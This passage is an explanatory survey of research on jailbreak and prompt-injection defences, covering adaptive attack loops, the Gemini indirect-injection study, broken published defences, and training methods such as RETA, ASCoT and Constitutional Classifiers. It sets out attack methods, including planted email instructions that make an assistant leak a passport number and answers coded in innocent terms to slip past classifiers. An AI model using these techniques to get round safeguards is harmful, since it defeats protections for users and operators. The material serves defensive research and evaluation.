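The conclusion is still plausible for a chatbot that answers open-ended questions, even without the argument from Gödel. Vassilev points out that people can disguise a request in countless ways, and that nobody could test every prompt a modern model can accept.

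Even if a successful prompt always exists, the proof gives no method for finding it, and the search may be cheap or practically impossible. Suppose an attacker tries random candidates at one cent each. Finding a successful one costs $10 on average if one in a thousand works, and $10 million if one in a billion does. Skilled attackers don't search at random and would pay less, but the cost can still differ greatly between models, as FAR.AI's searches for universal jailbreaks showed.

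NIST says the aim should be to make new exploits too expensive for attackers to find. Vassilev recommends a constant search for new attacks, regular updates to block them, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds.

Fast updates also reduce what an attacker gains from finding a template. A template that costs $10,000 to find is cheap if a thousand people can use it for a month, but much less attractive if the developer blocks it the next day. But Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm, because the update would come too late.

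## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An update protects a model from attacks that somebody has already found. An attacker with access to the updated model can start looking for the next one straight away, and can use the model's replies to guide the search.

### The loop behind an adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps:

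- **Propose:** the attacker writes some candidate prompts.
- **Score:** the attacker sends them to the defended system and rates how close each one came to the goal.
- **Select:** the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
- **Update:** the attacker uses the results to decide what to write next.

A customer who wants the leek soup recipe might write ten innkeeper's letters. Nine get a flat refusal, and one gets a reply that lists the ingredients but not the quantities. The customer keeps that letter, writes ten variations on it and tries again. A program can do the same, usually with one language model writing the letters and another rating the replies.

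An innocent rewording may contain the same words as an attack, but nobody chose it for its effect on the defence. An attacker using the loop chooses wordings for that effect, which is far more efficient than trying them at random. Suppose a customer's letter works only if it has two features, each of which appears independently in one letter in 100. A random letter has both about once in 10,000 tries. If the replies show when a letter has one of the features, the customer can keep that feature and look for the other, and finding both takes about 150 letters on average.

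The score therefore has to reward partial progress. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had trouble with this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, because an assistant either sends private data to the attacker or doesn't. One of their attacks scores each attempt by how many edits would turn the assistant's output into the command the attacker wants.

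A high attack score can also mislead the tester. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking program scored highly by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

The Gemini study is about planted instructions. In a typical test, a simulated user mentions a passport number and later in the conversation asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the passport number to the attacker. A real attacker wouldn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same text has to work in many different conversations.

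Shi and colleagues used three main attacks. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a language model writes and revises candidate attack texts using only Gemini's output. Actor-Critic also uses the probability that Gemini assigns to the attacker's command, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise that probability. In every setting, at least one of the three attacks produced a text that worked in over 70% of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to make.

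The team then built training data for Gemini 2.5. They created varied conversations with different tools, topics and private details. They ran the three attacks to find planted texts that worked, and had a language model adapt these to new situations, which produced many thousands more. To get a correct answer for each example, they gave the model an extra warning against revealing private information. A classifier compared each answer with the user's request, and the team kept only answers that did what the user had asked and ignored the planted text.

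The team fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. They included the email tool in training but held out the calendar tool. In the calendar test, the attacker shares an event with the user, and the attack succeeds if Gemini copies the private detail into the event's description. The test conversations and private details were also new.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5

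Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attack texts they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

The researchers then reran the three attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the ASR of the best text that each attack found.

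| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

They write that without the new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. They report an average reduction in ASR of about 47%. This appears to mean 47 percentage points, since the mean in the table fell from 89% to 42%, a relative reduction of about 53%.

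Comparing 18% with 94.6% exaggerates the effect of adapting. The 18% is an average over many texts and five tools, while the 94.6% is for the best text from the most successful attack on a single tool. Some of the old texts probably also did much better than 18%. But an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people will use the best text available, so the 94.6% is more relevant for that attacker.

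The new tool alone doesn't explain the failure. The training reduced the success of Actor-Critic and Beam Search more on the calendar tool than on the email tool, so it carried over to the calendar for those attacks. Only TAP remained nearly as successful there as before. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

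They also point out that the same attack algorithms generated the training data and the final tests. The study held out a tool but not a method of attack, so the results don't show how well the training protects against a different method. TAP reached 94.6% even though the developers had trained the model on TAP's earlier attacks.

Adding a warning after the retrieved text helped much more than the training did in this case. The warning tells the model not to reveal private information. With it, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But many users want an assistant to share some private information, such as a passport number with an airline, and a blanket warning would get in the way. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may be less effective against attacks with several steps.

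### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | ASR of 95% or more |
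| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | ASR of 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | ASR of 71% for PIGuard and 90% or more for the others |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; ASR of 95% for MELON |

The attacks came from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose new tokens. They are unreliable on language models, and the researchers used one only on RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model that trains on the results of its own attacks. It had five rounds to improve each attack, in 32 separate sessions, and had access to a description of the defence. The search method kept a pool of earlier attempts,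 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used some of these and their scores to write new candidates.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and the tests also differed. The table therefore can't show which defence is best.

### How StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore instructions in the material it reads. StruQ separates the two with reserved markers so the model can learn where the trusted part ends. For the soup chain's email assistant, a marker would separate the owner's request from a stranger's email. If the email asked for recipes, the example answer used in training would respond only to the owner's request.

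Meta SecAlign belongs to a family of defences that learn from preferences. Each training example has a prompt x with a planted instruction, a good answer y⁺ that does the user's task, and a bad answer y⁻ that obeys the planted instruction. A common loss for this kind of training is:

L = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is the probability before training, p_θ is the current probability, and β controls the strength of the preference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, p_θ equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1.

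He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, say that defences such as StruQ and SecAlign (the predecessor of Meta SecAlign) draw their attacks from a fixed mixture of templates. As in refusal training, a model can do well on these attacks by recognising the style of the templates.

Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ tried to make the model produce a particular phrase, and succeeded in every case they tested. They tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on the benchmark's static attacks. The search attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran one static template themselves, which gives a closer comparison:

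| System | ASR of the static template | ASR of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which is still very few. The medians exclude attacks that did not succeed within the 800-query limit, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger systems.

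PIGuard's resistance came with a large drop in ordinary task completion, from 74% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini withstood a quarter of the searches. Nasr and colleagues believe that attackers with a larger budget would overcome it too, but they didn't test this.

These searches were easier in one respect than those in the Gemini study, because each targeted a single, known combination of user request and attacker's goal. A text that succeeded after 37 queries might therefore fail in a different conversation.

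### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text for a simulated assistant to read and could watch its reasoning and tool use as it responded. They weren't told whether a defence was running. In every challenge, at least one person succeeded.

The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both had tried. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. Many people working independently have an advantage over one run of a program, but the best individual who attempted every scenario also beat the search, succeeding in 75%. Two others who attempted every scenario did worse than the search.

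Most individual submissions failed. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same actions both times, the retrieved text probably caused them. Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions to the MELON challenge succeeded. Participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON, so an operator who looked only at the success rates might overestimate its strength.

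### Reasoning-enabled task alignment

He et al. compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several existing defences, then built a defence of their own. On Qwen3 4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points, making the average increase across the two models 15.8 points.

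Some of that difference may come from easier targets rather than from the adaptation. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40 because they take more resources to run. For each model, the researchers chose 40 cases where a simple static attack had already worked on the undefended version. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the difference comes from this selection.

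He and colleagues blame the failures partly on a lack of variety in the training attacks. In a trial, they used reinforcement learning to generate new attacks and added them to a model's training set. Most of the new attacks used one of two templates, because nothing in the attacking model's training pushed it to explore further once it found an attack that worked. After the extra training, the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

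Their own method, called RETA, rewards the attacking model for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each generated attack, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of known strategies explains it. If E is that rating, the reward for variety is:

r = 1 − (E − 1)/4

An attack scores 0 if the dictionary explains it completely and 1 if the dictionary can't explain it. Another ship's-cook scene would score low, while the first innkeeper's letter would score high. Every 50 training steps, the researchers update the dictionary with successful attacks that it had explained poorly, so later innkeeper's letters would score low too.

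The defended model then trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the planted instruction, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning about that task before it acts. In its reasoning, the model has to identify anything in the latest retrieved text that is meant to redirect it, and check that its next action follows from the user's request alone. This check is harder to get round by rewording the attack, because the attacker cannot change the user's request.

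The researchers trained RETA on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested it on four other sets of tasks. The table gives averages over six adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Qwen3 4B: ASR | Qwen3 4B: user tasks completed | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Llama 3.1 8B: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.0% | 47.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 3.8% | 49.2% |

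No single attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against RETA. With no attack present, RETA completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended models: 60.8% versus 61.9% on Qwen, and 45.4% versus 48.5% on Llama.

Each ASR is a share of 240 attempts, from six attacks on each of 40 cases. On Qwen, attacks succeeded 7 times against RETA and 30 times against Meta SecAlign, a clear difference. On Llama, the counts were 9 and 12, which could easily be chance. RETA completed fewer user tasks under attack than Meta SecAlign on Qwen. He et al. found that RETA sometimes rejected information it needed for the user's task. In other cases, it called an instruction untrustworthy and then carried it out.

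The attacks in this study also seem weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. A search modelled on theirs succeeded in 57.5% of cases on the undefended Qwen model, whereas the original succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on undefended models. The lower rate may be because small models are worse at completing the attacker's task. But Meta SecAlign's average ASR was also lower here, at 12.5% or less compared with 96% in the earlier study, so RETA's ASR of 2.9% doesn't show how well it would resist the stronger search.

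### How strong an attacker should a test assume?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they aren't studying how hard each defence is to break. A developer could reasonably object that no real attacker has unlimited resources. Services can limit the number of queries, close suspicious accounts and hide a detector's scores, which the search attack had access to. Someone who plants an instruction in an email may never find out how the victim's assistant responded.

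Their reply comes from computer security, where testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defence may otherwise work only until somebody learns how it operates. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% with full information. They also argue that a defence has no real computational strength if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

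A median of 37 queries or a bill of $10 is far from unlimited, which weakens the objection further. The sender of a malicious email also doesn't need to see the victim's screen, because they can practise on their own account with the same assistant and then send the text that works best. Query limits would slow this down, but they would have to be very strict to stop a search that needs only a few dozen queries.

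A defence can still be useful after somebody breaks it, because attacks that take more effort deter some attackers. For example, in *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against a jailbreak detector from a reported 0% to as much as 53.4% by designing attacks for it. They then built a replacement that held a fully informed attacker to a 7% success rate at 13 times the computation.

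A useful security claim therefore has to describe what the attacker knows, sees and can do. Without those details, "Our chatbot resists 98% of attacks" is hard to interpret. The soup chain could instead report that a customer who knows how the filter works, sees only the chatbot's replies and sends up to 100 messages gets a secret recipe 5% of the time. Readers can check that claim and judge whether the chain's rivals are likely to try harder. The result still covers only the attackers in the test, and a better method may succeed more often.

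### What static tests are still good for

A static test can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. If a chatbot gives out the leek recipe in response to a ship's-cook scene from 2023, the developer has found a problem without an extensive search. Static tests also take little enough computation to run after every update, and reusing the same prompts makes it easier to tell whether the update broke something.

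Static tests also represent some real attackers, since many people paste in a template they found online and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such unsophisticated attempts. An operator who mainly faces such attackers can learn a lot from a static test, provided its templates resemble the ones in circulation.

Attacks developed without the defence can also reveal that an adaptive test has failed. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, once with texts optimised against the undefended model and once with texts optimised against the defence. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the texts optimised against the undefended model did better. They suspect that some defences made the feedback too noisy to guide the search, but left the model vulnerable to attacks developed elsewhere. A low adaptive ASR may therefore mean only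 that the search failed to find attacks that work, so they recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

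## Training meant to cover attacks not yet seen

Training can prepare a model for attacks that nobody has written yet if those attacks have something in common with the training data. Researchers have relied on different common features: the tactics, the activations that a successful jailbreak produces, the reasoning that shows a request is harmful, or the forbidden subject.

### Mining tactics from real conversations

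The most direct way to widen coverage is to train on many more tactics. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used a method called WildTeaming to look for them in two public collections of conversations with chatbots. They kept about 16,850 prompts that came from conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter and that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and described 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the request from its disguise in each prompt and named the tactics, including some beyond the original 35. The researchers merged the resulting 105,438 tactics into 5,688 groups with similar definitions.

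Language models made the training attacks by rewriting plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters removed rewrites that had lost the request or most of its harm. The models also disguised harmless requests in the same ways. For example, the ship's-cook scene might end with a question about scrubbing pots. The resulting collection, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. Kim and colleagues later compared it with their embedded templates.

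Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions plus various parts of WildJailbreak. The tests included new WildJailbreak prompts and a separate collection of human-written templates such as DAN.

| Safety data added | ASR, new WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, DAN-style templates | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
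| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

When the model was trained on all four kinds of data, the attack success rate was 12 percentage points higher on the outside templates than on WildJailbreak's own test. That test uses the same tactics and rewriting method as the training set, so it mostly measures resistance to new wordings of those tactics.

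The model trained only on harmful requests did best on the WildJailbreak test, but more than a third of the DAN-style attacks succeeded against it, and it refused over half of the disguised harmless prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse prompts written in the style of the generated attacks, whether or not they were harmful. Adding harmless prompts in the same style made the model more helpful and safer against templates from other sources. All of these tests used fixed prompts that were not adapted to the model's responses.

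### The Adversarial Déjà Vu hypothesis

Training on known tactics helps against future attacks only if those attacks reuse the same tactics. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" found in earlier ones.

The study covered 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills used in each attack and compressed them into a dictionary of basic skills, and language models wrote a readable description of each entry. Compression helps because many skills overlap. Asking a model to play a ship's cook and asking it to play a retiring innkeeper would count as two tactics in a simple list, but both could come under a single entry for role-play.

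In dictionary learning, a program represents each item as a list of numbers x and tries to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries dⱼ. The usual form of the method minimises:

‖x − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The weight aⱼ measures how much of entry j the item contains. The first term is the error that remains after combining the entries. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so each item is represented by only a few entries. An innkeeper's letter in Faroese might be represented by two, one for role-play and one for translation.

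Dabas and colleagues found that a few skills from earlier attacks could explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations kept improving as their dictionary covered more skills. They then developed Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which trains a model on varied combinations of these skills rather than on individual collected attacks. They report that ASCoT substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several messages, while keeping over-refusal low. Adding more data did not make up for covering fewer skills.

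No training set could include every combination. A dictionary of only 50 skills would allow 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, each of which could be worded in countless ways. ASCoT therefore depends on the model generalizing from the combinations in its training data to new ones.

### A skill missing from the dictionary

Under the hypothesis, new attacks are "largely" recombinations, so some may not be. If an attack relies on a skill outside the dictionary, even the best combination of entries should leave a large error. In that case, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect ASCoT to stop the attack.

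It may be hard to tell whether a dictionary is missing a skill. One compiled before the past-tense study might have had no entry for changing the tense, but it might have had one for making a request look innocent. That entry would describe the new attack quite well, but it would also describe most other jailbreaks, and training on examples of it might not help with questions about the past. A model trained on the dictionary's skills may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that the dictionary describes well.

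A better test would be to remove one skill, such as translation, from both the dictionary and the training data, and then attack the model using that skill. If the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply, the defence would be limited to the skills in its dictionary. If it stayed low, the training would have taught the model something more general than the hypothesis claims.

An experiment on another defence suggests that adding known attacks can leave such holes. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer, which learns from example attacks how to shift a model's activations towards refusal. They used StrongReject, an automated grader that scores how harmful and specific an answer is. On Mistral 7B, PAIR scored 63% with no defence and 38% after AlphaSteer had trained only on GCG attacks. Adding AutoDAN to the training data lowered PAIR's score only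 to 37%, and then adding GPTFuzz, which also generates jailbreaks automatically, lowered it to 36%. It fell to 8% once PAIR and the other remaining families were added. AlphaSteer doesn't train on combinations of skills, so ASCoT might do better.

Taking the attacks from research papers may also affect the evidence. Researchers build on one another's work, which makes recombination likely, although journals and conferences reward novelty. Attackers who work in private may have different habits. Published adaptive tests of ASCoT are hard to find. A test in which the attacker knew the dictionary and searched for skills outside it would be especially useful.

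### Latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers

A jailbreak's words affect the answer only through the activations they produce. Latent adversarial training (LAT) therefore attacks the activations directly, without looking for a prompt. In general form, it solves:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ]

Here h is the model's activations on a harmful request, and δ is a change to them no larger than ε. The loss L is high when the model complies. The inner step finds the change most likely to make the model comply, and the outer step trains the parameters θ so that the model refuses despite that change. If the ship's cook and innkeeper prompts shift the activations in similar ways, training against that shift could cover both. The training would not cover a jailbreak that moves the activations further than ε.

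Circuit Breakers, also known as representation rerouting, trains a model on a set of harmful material so that its activations on that material become unrelated to the original ones. The model then has no meaningful activations to build a harmful answer from. Nasr and colleagues later broke this defence with adaptive attacks.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, both methods did well against JailbreakChat templates and persuasive requests. They don't have to recognise a particular wording, but they still depend on which requests, harmful answers and changes the developer includes.

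### Simulating jailbroken activations

Chen and colleagues developed a way to find such changes without any examples of jailbreaks. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small network that corrects the model's activations as it answers.

The search starts with plain harmful requests that the model refuses. It looks for varied directions that cause a large, consistent change in a later layer when added to the activations in an early layer. The basic search doesn't select for harmful answers, but many of the directions produce them. On average, 148 of the 512 directions found for Llama 3 8B turned the refusal of a given request into a harmful answer.

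The small network, f, gives each set of activations a score, which training makes higher for refusals. Its gradient, ∇f(h), is the direction in which the score rises fastest. While the model answers, the system moves the activations in that direction several times:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

The number η sets the size of each step. Training makes the gradient large around simulated jailbreaks and close to zero around harmless prompts, so ordinary answers should hardly change. The program then keeps searching for new directions where the gradient is weak, and the network trains on the activations those directions produce.

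The training data were 1,000 plain harmful requests, 500 ordinary prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers tested the defence on six families of jailbreak, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, using requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The table gives the average StrongReject score, followed by the share of borderline harmless prompts that the model refused.

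| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9%; 7.4% refused | 59.7%; 1.7% refused | 33.3%; 4.6% refused |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.9%; 49.0% refused | 5.4%; 83.3% refused | 5.7%; 35.5% refused |
| LAT | 5.1%; 38.4% refused | 6.7%; 32.3% refused | 5.8%; 28.3% refused |
| Simulated activations | 4.0%; 16.6% refused | 5.3%; 20.7% refused | 4.5%; 23.3% refused |

The three defences reduced harm by similar amounts, so they differ mainly in over-refusal. The new method may have had an advantage on the over-refusal test, because its 500 borderline prompts came from the same benchmark, OR-Bench. Even so, it made Mistral refuse about a fifth of the test's harmless prompts, up from less than 2%.

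Chen and colleagues also ran two adaptive versions of GCG on Mistral. The original attack scored 7.1% against the defence. Optimising the attack string against the defended model raised the score to 12.6%, and also searching for activations that were hard for the network to correct raised it to 15.5%. These scores are well below the 63.3% on the undefended model. But both adaptive versions use gradients, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable for attacking language models, so a search that revises attacks in ordinary language might do better.

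### Making disguised requests look plain

A related method gives the model a target to match. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model so that a disguised request produces the same activations as the plain version. They compare the two at the last few tokens before the answer, which are the same in both prompts:

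L = Σ ‖h_θ(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

The sum covers those tokens in every layer, with h₀ taken from the model before training and h_θ from the model during training. If the soup chatbot refuses a plain question about leek soup, the ship's-cook version of that question should produce the same internal state and the same refusal.

Shah and colleagues compared training on activations with output consistency training, which trains the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both versions of a request. They trained each of five models on about 100 pairs of harmful requests, mostly rewritten by PAIR, along with 100 harmless ones, and tested them on new requests. Training on activations reduced the attack success rate of static jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the models.

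They then trained an attacking model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded nearly every time when the model had no defence, but almost never against three of the models trained on activations. Training on outputs was much less reliable against it.

The method also works for prompt injection, where the disguised version is a task with a planted instruction. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, output training had the lower ASR on one static benchmark (4.4% compared with 29.6%) but the higher ASR under adaptive attack (57.4% compared with 37.0%). Neither method held up against adaptive injections on Google's Gemma 4.

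To measure the training's side effects, the researchers mainly used tests of general knowledge and ordinary tasks. Models trained on activations usually lost a few points on these tests, which don't measure over-refusal.

### Reasoning before answering

Another approach trains the model to examine the request before it answers. Proactive safety reasoning, proposed in 2025, trains the model to assess the user's intent. Deliberative alignment, developed at OpenAI, teaches it to reason through written safety policies. The soup chatbot might reason that the boy in the galley is asking for a house recipe, that its policy forbids sharing one, and that the fictional setting makes no difference. The same reasoning would apply to the innkeeper's letter, even if neither prompt appeared in the training data.

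Wang and colleagues' Safety Reasoning with Guidelines applies the same idea. It weakened most jailbreaks without training on any, but PAIR still succeeded more than half the time.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Shah and colleagues cite research in which models recognised a request as harmful early in their reasoning, then gradually reasoned their way to complying. Other attacks influence the reasoning from outside. Shah and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the bet behind deliberative alignment "is not fully paying out". The evidence shows that reasoning models remain vulnerable, but it doesn't include a comparison of the same model with and without deliberative alignment, so the method could still be an improvement.

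Their own experiment tests how much a refusal depends on the reasoning before it. They took reasoning that an undefended model had written while complying with a jailbreak, gave it to the trained models as if it were their own, and had them write only the final answer. Models trained on outputs often went on to give a harmful answer, while models trained on activations usually refused.

Most users can't replace a chatbot's reasoning, so this is more a diagnostic test than a realistic attack. It suggests that a model's refusal can be determined before it starts to reason, and that such a refusal is harder to overturn by changing the reasoning. However, output consistency training differs from deliberative alignment, and a model that has learned to check its reasoning against a policy might detect the problem.

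### Training data from written rules

Developers often know what they want to protect, even if they don't know how people will ask for it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this knowledge to train detectors for Anthropic's models. They started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The soup chain's version might restrict the quantities and methods in its secret recipes but permit general advice on cooking leeks.

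A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise them, using known jailbreak techniques singly and in combination. Another model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model before it finishes. When the rules change, the developer can generate new training data without waiting for new attacks to accumulate.

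Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. They knew how the system was built and could revise their attacks, so this was an adaptive test. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

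The improved version covered chemical weapons and was tested against 5,681 prepared attacks. These used transformations absent from the training data, and some were entirely new jailbreaks. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

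The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak dataset the classifiers caught. The test may therefore not have been fully independent of the settings, although tuning only two thresholds leaves little room to overfit to thousands of attacks. A bigger limitation is that the participants attacked only the prototype, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

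### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic later tested more practical versions against people. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the original design by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by having the model answer in terms that seemed innocent without the question. For example, if a customer told the soup chatbot to call leeks "candles", a classifier that saw only the answer would read instructions for softening candles.

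The researchers therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To reduce the cost, they then added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system combines the two raw scores:

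z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to the original design |
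|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two language-model stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no harder to break than the original, there would still be about a 15% chance, given the number of attempts on each, that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would be in the final one. The calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't, and the questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

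Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their version of the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new architecture. An average over all traffic can also understate the burden on scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did find some for the version with two language-model stages, using automated tools and considerable effort, so the programme's result depended on how capable its participants were.

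Written rules work best for subjects a developer can describe in advance. They would be harder to apply to prompt injections, which often contain no request that is harmful in itself.

### How far each test lies from its training data

These results can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The 14% for WildJailbreak is the share of attacks that succeeded, the 4% for simulated activations on Llama is an average harm score, and the figures for the newest classifiers are counts of vulnerabilities found in hundreds of thousands of attempts. The tests also vary in how different they were from training.

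| Defence | Attacks used in training | New in the test | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Requests disguised with mined tactics | Wordings, and a separate set of templates | Many of the tactics |
| ASCoT | Combinations of skills from earlier papers | Attacks not used to build the dictionary | Most of the skills, if the hypothesis is right |
| Simulated activations | None | All six families of jailbreak | The kinds of harmful request |
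| Activation consistency, for jailbreaks | About 100 rewrites per model | Requests, and an attacker trained against the defence | Rewording as the general method |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 static test | Examples from rules, with known disguises | Transformations and some whole jailbreaks | The forbidden subject |

Chen and colleagues' test is in one sense the furthest from its training data, because the training included no jailbreaks. But all six attack families were public by 2023, so researchers designing a defence in 2026 knew which attacks it would have to withstand. The Constitutional Classifiers faced more recent and more varied attacks, including some by people trying to break the system, but only on subjects that the rules covered.

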